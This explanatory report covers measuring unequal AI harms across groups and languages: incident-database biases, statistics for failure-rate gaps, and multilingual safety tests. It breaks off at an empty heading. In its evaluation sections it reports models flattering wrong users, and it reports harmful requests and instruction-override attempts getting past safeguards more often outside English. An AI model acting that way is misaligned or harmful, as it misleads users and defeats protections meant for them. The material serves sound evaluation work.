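The estimate's bigger weakness for the question of who bears the burden is that it applies ChatGPT's average figures to every chatbot and every age group. But most of the high-profile suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a role involve teenagers. Character-based chatbots, which tend to agree with users rather than challenge them, are popular with teenagers, and the largest, Character.AI, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. The failure rate for teenagers could have risen while the overall rate fell, and these data would not show it.

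### Who chooses to use AI

People mostly choose whether to use a chatbot, and richer countries use them more. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3% in the United States, 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. The gap between North and South had grown from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report of Microsoft's next release.

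The gap in percentage points is widening, but people in the North have remained between 1.7 and 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. Internet access explains a good part of this difference, since 90.1% of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 31% for the North and 23% for the South, which lowers the ratio to 1.3.

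The remaining gap probably has several causes, including income, digital skills and language. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply in countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. It also found that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Low-resource languages have little text available for training AI models, however many people speak them.

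AI use seems to rise when models get better at a language. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, and Microsoft attributes much of this to models improving in Korean and Japanese. On a general knowledge test in Japanese, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in 2023 and GPT-4o about 80% in 2024. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, but the models were also improving in other ways, Japan was introducing national AI policies, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI use. If the explanation is right, improving models in a language makes them fail less often but also leads more people to use them, so the total number of failures could rise or fall.

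Microsoft's measure is a limited guide to exposure. It counts anyone who used AI at least once in the period, so a person who asked one question counts the same as a person who asks fifty a day. Microsoft also derives the measure from data on its own products and adjusts that data for each country's mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustment is larger where few people own a Windows computer. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reported that the second-quarter release covered 147 economies, which leaves dozens without a figure.

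AI use also varies within countries in ways that national averages don't show. Gibson (2026), in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*, reports that large firms in OECD countries are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm, and that use differs widely between generations.

### Exposure that nobody chooses

Usage figures leave out people who are judged by AI systems they didn't choose to use. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The student could have avoided the system only by staying away from school. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its study of AI incidents involving children.

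*From Incidents to Insights* sorted 962 entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by who had been harmed. Of these incidents, 39% harmed members of the public in situations they could not opt out of, such as walking down a street, crossing a border or applying to a government office. Users were harmed in 35%, and some incidents harmed both groups. These are shares of reported incidents, not of all failures.

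People who seldom choose to use AI can still be heavily exposed to it. A family whose benefit claim goes through an automated fraud check every month may have no internet access, so Microsoft would count it as not using AI. A map of chatbot use would therefore show little AI exposure among some of the people most exposed to automated decisions.

Microsoft's country table has no equivalent for people exposed to AI without choosing it. Mengesha and colleagues note that outsiders rarely know how many decisions an organisation automates. The deployer (the organisation using the system) usually has this number because it processes the cases, and it could publish the number broken down by group.

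Some people are harmed without using an AI system or being the subject of its decisions. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. Because the girls had never used the app, counting uses or decisions would give them an exposure of zero. An estimate of their burden would have to start from the number of images other people made.

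### How a harm gets into a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a failure must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. The biases at each stage multiply. Nobody has measured the real chances of passing each stage, but an invented example illustrates the effect. If one group's failures have a 50% chance of passing each stage, 1.6% of them reach the database. If another group's have a 30% chance, only 0.07% do, so a moderate disadvantage at every stage makes them about 21 times less likely to appear.

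A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media passes all six stages easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

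Very few people supply the reports that a database collects. When Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined the AIID as of May 2024 in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, the top seven entries in its list of submitters accounted for over 70% of the 657 incidents. The seven included "Anonymous" and a rival database. Four named people had supplied about half of all incidents. The pool of submitters has since widened somewhat. By 2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

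The database's contents depend partly on what these few people look for. *From Incidents to Insights* found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and warned that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports on police systems. One prolific submitter said in conversation that they stop collecting reports on an incident when they run out of time or when new articles add nothing interesting.

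Almost all the media reports in the AIID are in English. Agarwal and Nene found that the outlets supplying the most reports were all British or American, with *The Guardian* first. They also looked at AIAAIC, another collection of incidents, which records countries. The United States accounted for 46.9% of its incidents and India for 2.3%, although India has about four times as many people. Only about 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States, according to the figure Mengesha and colleagues used. The comparison is loose because AIAAIC covers every kind of AI, including self-driving cars, but it suggests that press attention is a major reason the American share is so high.

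Prominent companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, cautions that the incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A failure in a small firm's product for one local market is less likely to make the news.

The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, potential dangers and unrelated stories, so it does not depend on volunteers. By 2026 it listed 9,218 incidents, over six times as many as the AIID. Some of that difference is double counting, because the monitor processes news in four-day windows and may treat a later article about the same event as a new incident. It also can only include events that journalists have written about.

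Combining incident databases doesn't eliminate the gaps in their coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three datasets, for a total of 9,705 news articles, but describes its results as covering only incidents visible in the media. Jiao and colleagues also used three databases, and 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents involving children came from the OECD monitor. They did not code incidents by country or region, so they could not report a geographic distribution. They also warn that their sources are mainly in English and that children in regions with little reporting are probably underrepresented.

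Slow harms are hard to see even in well-covered countries. Jiao and colleagues coded 316 incidents as sexualisation and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. Parents, police and reporters can point to a fake nude image as a distinct event, but a child may gradually become dependent on a chatbot without any such event. The researchers therefore caution against reading the ranking as evidence that sexualisation does more damage.

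When a country has no entries in an AI incident database, an analyst can't tell whether its AI systems worked well or nobody reported the failures. Air pollution data has a similar gap wherever there is no monitor, but an environmental agency knows where its monitors are, so it can mark the unmonitored areas and estimate pollution levels between monitors. Incident databases have no comparable list of the places, languages and kinds of harm that journalists cover.

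### What the databases can show about distribution

Incident databases can show that a kind of failure happens and that it has harmed a particular kind of person. A single well-documented wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error is enough to show both. *From Incidents to Insights* also uses the databases to show how harm came about and how companies, courts and legislators responded. With duplicates removed, the databases give a minimum number of cases.

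The databases can't show which type of harm is most common, or whether one group is harmed more than another or at a higher rate. Nearly half of AIAAIC entries come from the United States and few come from India, but this doesn't mean that Americans suffer nearly half of the world's AI harm or that Indians are safe. Changes over time are somewhat better evidence, provided that exposure is known and reporting has stayed steady.

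Comparing two groups can still be informative when the one with less press coverage has more recorded failures per use. If that group's failures are less likely to be reported, its true failure rate must be higher than the other group's by an even larger factor than the records show. Small counts can still produce this pattern by chance, and the analyst needs exposure figures for both groups, which are often missing. If the less-covered group has fewer recorded failures per use, the comparison supports no conclusion.

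Mandatory reporting could improve the data, but the laws Mengesha and colleagues reviewed, as of May 2026, do little to help compare harms between groups. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems but does not require anyone to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm or loss of control over a system. Neither state's law would cover a wrongly stopped benefit payment.

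## How to measure a gap in failure rates between groups

By testing a system directly, evaluators can find failures that incident databases miss. They give it a set of messages in each language, count the failures and compare the rates. The failure rate is the easiest part of a burden to measure, but a careless comparison can rank the groups in the wrong order or show a gap where none exists.

### Counting both errors

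A safety system can let harmful messages through or block harmless ones. The first error should be measured as a share of all harmful messages and the second as a share of all harmless ones. Otherwise, the rates depend on the mix of harmful and harmless messages in the test.

A filter that never flags anything has a wrongful-flag rate of 0%, even though it misses every harmful message. Sabadin and colleagues found this when they tested a keyword filter based on HurtLex, a list of offensive words in over fifty languages. HurtLex lists its Hindi words in Devanagari script, but the Hindi test messages were in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is. The filter therefore matched none of them and missed every hateful Hindi message. It wrongly flagged 0% of the harmless Hindi messages and 53% of the harmless English ones, so on this measure Hindi speakers were the best treated of the eleven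 language groups.

Other systems make the opposite error and flag too many harmless prompts from the badly served group. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own guard model, gives both error rates by language group. In Indic languages, the family that includes Hindi, the smaller version missed only 5.8% of harmful prompts but flagged 68.5% of harmless ones, compared with 22.1% in English. Making it less sensitive in these languages would wrongly block fewer people but let more harmful prompts through.

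A developer can reduce one type of error by moving the threshold for a flag, but this increases the other, so evaluators also need a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. The usual one is the AUC, the probability that the system rates a random harmful message as more harmful than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A chatbot's answer can be harmless simply because the model didn't understand the request. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, told four small open models to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi and audited the harmless answers. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model said it had trouble with the language or produced something useless. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore be a sign of incompetence, and that protection may disappear as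 the model gets better at the language. A low rate of needless refusals can be equally misleading. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo refused 47.9% of harmless requests in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic, but this doesn't show that it serves Amharic speakers better.

### Differences and ratios can disagree

Suppose a developer improves a system and the failure rate falls for both groups of users:

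| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Group B's failure rate | 20% | 12% |
| Difference (B − A) | 10 points | 7 points |
| Ratio of failures (B ÷ A) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of correct results (B ÷ A) | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The difference shrank because group B now has 80 fewer failures per 1,000 uses and group A only 50 fewer, but the ratio grew because A's failures halved while B's fell by 40%. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) point out in *Measuring health disparities* that the two measures can move in opposite directions whenever both groups' rates rise or fall together. WHO's *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* gives an example from Rwanda, where births to teenagers fell from 43.7 to 35.2 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2019. The difference between the poorest and richest fifths of the population narrowed, but the ratio grew. WHO recommends reporting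 both measures, though Harper, King and Young (2013) note in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* that studies don't often do so.

The difference is more directly useful for estimating burden, because multiplying it by exposure gives the number of extra failures, which is 70 per 1,000 uses in the example. Ratios are better at revealing unequal risks of rare failures, as *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues. If a chatbot gives lethal advice in 0.01% of one group's conversations and 0.05% of another's, the difference is only 0.04 percentage points, but the second group faces five times the risk.

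A ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or correct results. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* makes the same point about measuring the presence or absence of disease. In the table, the ratio of failures moved away from equality while the ratio of correct results moved towards it. The "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation requires one group's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times another's. An evaluator who applied the same cutoff to correct results would pass this system both times, even though group B has 2.4 times as many failures.

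Ratios become unstable when the best group's failure rate is close to zero, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) warns in a study of face verification. PolyGuard, another guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested, missed 40% of hateful messages in romanised Hindi and 0.7% in English, a ratio of more than 50. The English rate came from one missed message out of about 140, so a second miss would have halved the ratio but left the difference at about 39 percentage points.

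### The gap that chance produces

Many evaluations compare the best-served language with the worst-served one. The measured gap is almost always above zero, even if the system serves everyone equally, because test results vary by chance. For example, if a filter's true miss rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and each language is tested with 100 harmful messages, the measured rate in any one language will typically be off by about 3 points, since √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03. The highest rate will often be near 15% and the lowest near 6%. Sabadin and colleagues simulated this 20,000 times and found an average gap of 9.2 points.

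The gap due to chance, in percentage points, depends on the number of languages and messages:

| Languages compared | 100 messages each | 200 messages each | 400 messages each | 800 messages each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a system fails equally often in every language, its measured failure rates will usually differ by chance. Testing four times as many messages in each language roughly halves the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates. Testing more languages widens it, so a developer who tests twenty languages will tend to look less fair than one who tests five with the same number of messages in each.

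The underlying statistical result is older. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of disparity between groups and found that all of them exaggerate it on average, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error:

Expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

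In the example with ten languages, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.0009, so the languages' failure rates appear to differ by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, all of it noise. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance corrects the measure.

Lum and colleagues showed that the correction can reverse a conclusion. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and checked how well it identified high earners in each racial and age group. The uncorrected measure showed a statistically significant disparity, but the corrected one was not significantly different from zero. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or roughly 15 people. Dropping such small groups could reduce the noise, but it would also leave out people who may already be overlooked.

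### Why the usual interval fails

Analysts often calculate a margin of error with the bootstrap. They draw messages at random from each language's test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size for each language. They then recompute the gap. They repeat the whole process thousands of times and use the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error.

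Resampling doesn't give a reliable interval for the gap between the best and worst groups. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so if the true gap is zero, nearly every resample gives a gap above zero. Resampling also adds noise to rates that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues calculate that a resampled rate has almost twice the sampling variance of the original. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, the supposed 95% interval never contained a true gap of zero, and it contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

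Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" variance subtracts both rounds of noise. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of their simulations. But it measures the spread across all groups, so it doesn't give the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

### How a permutation test works

A permutation test estimates how large the gap would be if language made no difference. With ten languages and 100 harmful messages in each, the analyst has 1,000 outcomes, each a catch or a miss. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, assigns 100 to each language and computes the gap again. The average gap over thousands of shuffles is the gap to expect from chance alone. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the observed one.

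Suppose the observed gap is 20 points, the average shuffled gap is 9, and only 2 of 5,000 shuffles reach 20. Chance is then a very poor explanation for the gap, but the 11-point excess is not an estimate of the true gap. When one language is far worse than the others, chance adds less than 9 points to the observed gap, so subtracting 9 takes off too much.

*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) develops such tests for comparing a model's fairness between two groups, and warns that analysts often misapply them. If two groups have the same average score but a different spread, naively shuffling the group labels can wrongly indicate a difference in the averages. Yes-or-no outcomes avoid this problem because groups with the same rate also have the same spread. The analyst must still shuffle harmful and harmless messages separately, or a language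 could appear to be treated differently only because its test set has more harmful messages.

Related messages also have to stay together when they are shuffled. Test writers often produce many messages from one template by swapping in the names of different groups, and a filter that misses one will probably miss the others. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 hateful messages per language but only about 20 templates, so they shuffled whole templates. This made the gap expected from chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with 140 unrelated messages.

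### How many messages a test needs

According to Sabadin and colleagues, if the failure rate is 10% in the other languages, about 200 messages per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language whose failure rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 messages per language. These numbers are for each kind of error, so a test of eleven languages and two kinds of error needs 11 × 2 × 200 = 4,400 messages to detect a 10-point gap and 17,600 to detect a 5-point gap, or more if many messages share templates.

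Even a large test set can be too small once an evaluator divides it into subsets. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), the source of most of the messages in this study, contains 36,582 test cases written by native-speaking experts in ten languages. Only about 140 cases per language cover hate without slurs or open insults.

The textbook formula for a confidence interval is a poor choice for the failure rate in a single language, but good alternatives exist. If a filter misses none of 100 harmful messages, the formula gives 0% with no margin of error, as though a miss were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that such intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 3.7% for this filter. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the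 Results* (2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

### Five moderation systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues applied these methods to five open systems: the HurtLex keyword filter, a classifier that scores toxicity, the small and large versions of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. The hateful messages contained no slurs or open insults. The harmless ones resembled hate on the surface, for example by quoting it in order to object. For each system, the table gives the gap between the best and worst language and the gap expected from chance, in percentage points:

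| System | Harmless flagged: gap | Expected from chance | Hate missed: gap | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 9.9 (without Hindi) | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

All five gaps in missed hate are larger than chance would explain, although the evidence is weaker for the toxicity classifier (p = 0.03). The gaps in wrongful flags for both larger guard models are no larger than chance would explain, so the large Qwen3Guard's low rate of wrongful flags in romanised Hindi may be noise.

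The same test weakens one of the researchers' claims, that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in both directions. PolyGuard flags 69.0% of harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and misses 15.9% of hateful ones, compared with at most 5.7% in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi. The finding about hateful messages is well supported, but the finding about harmless messages is based on a gap of 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 12.6.

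There is better evidence that the larger Qwen3Guard improved in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and romanised Hindi. PolyGuard had the same AUCs as the large Qwen3Guard, with an average of 0.81 in the nine languages, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, even though its training data included both Arabic and romanised Hindi. The messages were also readable, since individual native speakers sorted them with an accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, averaged over harmful and harmless messages.

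In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers scored only 0.70 because they considered many of the supposedly harmless messages hateful.

Three guard models are a small sample for a claim about model size, and only two of them belong to the same family. *HaloGuard 1.0* provides some further evidence. In English, the larger version of the model had fewer wrongful flags than the smaller one (16.1% versus 22.1%) and the same rate of misses (0.3%). In Indic languages, the larger version also had fewer wrongful flags (60.7% versus 68.5%), but it had more misses (9.3% versus 5.8%).

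The study used PolyGuard, like Qwen3Guard, outside its intended task. The messages are artificial and were not translated from a common original, so some languages may have harder messages than others. None of the eleven languages is low-resource, so the measured gaps are probably smaller than those elsewhere. The researchers' ties to Tuteliq give them a commercial interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on words. This is a reason to be cautious about their explanation of the failures, but much less so about the gap statistics, which anyone can check with a short simulation.

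### What a report of a gap must contain

Sabadin and colleagues propose most of the following items as a reporting standard. It is not yet common practice. The figures show what it would look like for hate missed by the large Qwen3Guard:

- The rate for every language, the number of messages and a Wilson interval, with the same for wrongful flags. In romanised Hindi the filter missed 77% of about 140 messages, which gives an interval of roughly 70% to 83%, or wider after allowing for shared templates.
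- The gap as a difference and as a ratio: 68.6 points, or nine times the English rate.
- The gap expected under equal service and the p-value: 23.5 points, p < 0.001.
- The AUC next to native speakers' accuracy on the same messages: 0.54 against 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

The report also has to state the model version and the threshold. Qwen3Guard can label a message "controversial" as well as "unsafe". The small version's rate of wrongful flags is 23% to 50%, depending on the language, when only "unsafe" counts as a flag, and 68% to 85% when "controversial" counts too. Test messages may also be harder in some languages than in others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) addresses this with an item response model, a statistical method borrowed from exam scoring.

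Finally, readers need to know who decided what counted as a failure, and how reliable those decisions were in each language. Nawal and colleagues used an AI model to grade answers for harm on a five-point scale. It gave exactly the same score as a native speaker for 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese answers and 78% of Hindi answers, so a gap of a few points between those languages could come from the grader. Human labels have errors too. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 of its guard models' apparent mistakes on English tests and concluded that the test's label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent wrongful flags. The company was judging its own product by its own rules, so it may have been generous. But if mislabelling is even half that common, and more common in some languages than others, it could create a gap in miss rates between languages in which the filter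 works equally well.

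## Safety failures across languages

Many AI models fail more often in other languages than in English, but some are least safe in English. In tests published in 2026, six chatbots all gave worse election information in Spanish than in English, while xAI's Grok models complied with harmful requests more often in English than in Bengali or Swahili. The gap depends on the language, the model and the kind of failure.

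### Why safety training may not carry over

Developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by giving it example answers and by having people rate its own answers. Most of this material is in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and traces weak safety in other languages partly to a shortage of data. Models' initial training includes little text in these languages, and few native speakers rate their answers. Filtering the data carefully can also help. In a Hindi experiment covered by the review, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

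Developers may also overlook the problem, because many safety tests are translated from English and miss local dangers. For example, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model, responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test written in English is unlikely to cover those products.

A third explanation is that a model can understand a harmful request without the request triggering a refusal. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result is the English "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to whether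 a model refuses. They did the same in each African language and calculated how much of the English signal was present:

Share retained = (English direction · other language's direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A share of 100% means that harmful prompts move the model as far along the refusal direction as they do in English, and a negative share means that they move it the other way. These are the results for literal translations, measured at the sixteenth layer:

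| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The share was below 10% everywhere except Swahili in Llama. Having native speakers rewrite the prompts to suit local culture made little difference at this layer, so unfamiliar phrasing is probably not the main cause.

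In one case Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it apparently understood the request. But the models often repeated the prompt, switched languages or produced garbled Amharic, which suggests that poor comprehension also contributes to the problem. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't strengthen the signal to see whether refusals increased. They also tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had not specifically trained them to be safe in African languages. Other studies have found that the refusal direction works across languages that safety training covers. The signal may therefore be missing because the models lacked specific safety training in these languages, rather than because it can't transfer to them.

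### From early warnings to a joint government test

Research on this gap began with models that developers have since replaced, so the early figures are not estimates of today's risk. In 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues distinguished people who deliberately attack a chatbot's safeguards from ordinary users who ask in their own language. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Deng's team found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Other early studies found that translating a harmful request could get around safeguards that worked in English.

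*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that government AI institutes later ran together. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. An AI judge assessed every answer, and human reviewers then checked its verdicts. The results below use the human verdicts except where stated.

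The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and model B 73.7%. Scores in other languages tended to be slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. The two models therefore differed by about as much as the largest differences between languages. In Kiswahili, they differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm.

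The gap also depended on the type of request. Models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. In the Japanese team's tests, these attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. On privacy, the models did worse in English. Their rate of acceptable answers was about 8 points lower than in the best other language for model A and 14 points lower for model B. French had almost no overall gap because the models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy questions, but 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override instructions.

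Averages also hide differences in ordinary advice. For a prompt about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer was to avoid contact and tell the authorities, while the Farsi answer was to talk to the neighbour. In 21 of 496 Farsi cases, the answer was unacceptable in Farsi but acceptable in English.

Some answers were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. The reviewer, who assessed the answers by Canadian standards, also found that some prompts no longer tested anything, such as one about a T. S. Eliot poem whose copyright had already expired in Canada.

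### When the AI judge misses failures

The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu cases and 10.6% of Mandarin cases. The rate was 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French and 6.7% for Korean, and no more than 5% for the other four languages, including English. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

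On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable. The AI judge caught 41 of them and wrongly flagged none, so an evaluator who relied on it would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the second model, the judge caught 11 of 30 failures, which would have lowered the reported rate from 7.5% to less than 3%. If a judge misses more failures in Japanese than in English, it can hide a real gap in failure rates between the two languages.

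Human verdicts also had weaknesses, since most languages had few reviewers and the Japanese reviewers could see which model had written an answer and what the AI judge had decided. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences in verdict between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, and the rest to reviewers judging similar answers differently. The results come mostly from a single run per language. The institutes did the testing around February 2025, so the results describe an older generation of models.

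### Consistency across Indian languages

Hindi and Odia speakers can get different treatment from the same model, even though both languages have tens of millions of speakers. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models produced 60,000 answers, which GPT-4o classified as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous.

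For a given model and prompt, all 12 answers got the same label only 12.8% of the time. A single different label counts as disagreement, so this figure can be low even when most answers get the same label. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time. The labels also overlap, since the instructions to human reviewers allowed an appropriate refusal to count as "safe" or as "refusal". Some of the disagreement may therefore come from giving the same behaviour different labels. GPT-4o's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

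The differences between models are easier to interpret:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 27.1% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 | 49.5% | 16.0% |

An Odia speaker's risk depends heavily on which model the product uses. Results also varied by language, with safe answers more common in Hindi and Marathi, and refusals and ambiguous answers more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, even though it gave unsafe answers to many prompts overall, so a Punjabi speaker using it could get too little help and too little protection. All 60,000 answers are in South Asian languages, so the study is better evidence of differences among these languages than of a gap with English.

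### Agreeing with whatever the user says

A model can also fail by agreeing with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages on topics from entertainment to illegal activities. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. Instead of having the model write its own answer, they calculated which of the two it assigned a higher probability, averaged over the length of the answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing answer was more likely.

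The researchers divided the languages into three groups: 19 with a lot of training text, 14 with less, and 5 that are almost absent from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. The last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

| Model | Much text | Less text | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
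| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model did worst in the third group, and the gap was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. A model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing answer about half the time, so much of the rise from around 25% towards 50% could come from models being less able to tell the two answers apart, not more inclined to agree. Rates well above 50% are harder to explain this way, and several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though they might have been favouring some feature of the wording. These results give reason to doubt the models' reliability, but they don't establish how often a Khmer speaker would read an agreeing answer.

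Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in the middle group as in the first, so a shortage of text need not lead to a gap. Shah and colleagues credit training and vocabularies designed for Indian languages. Models break text into pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary built mainly for English splits words in other scripts into many small tokens. In some models, languages with more tokens per word had higher sycophancy rates. The researchers call this causal evidence, but these languages also tend to have little training data, and the study can't fully separate the two factors.

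### Models that are least safe in English

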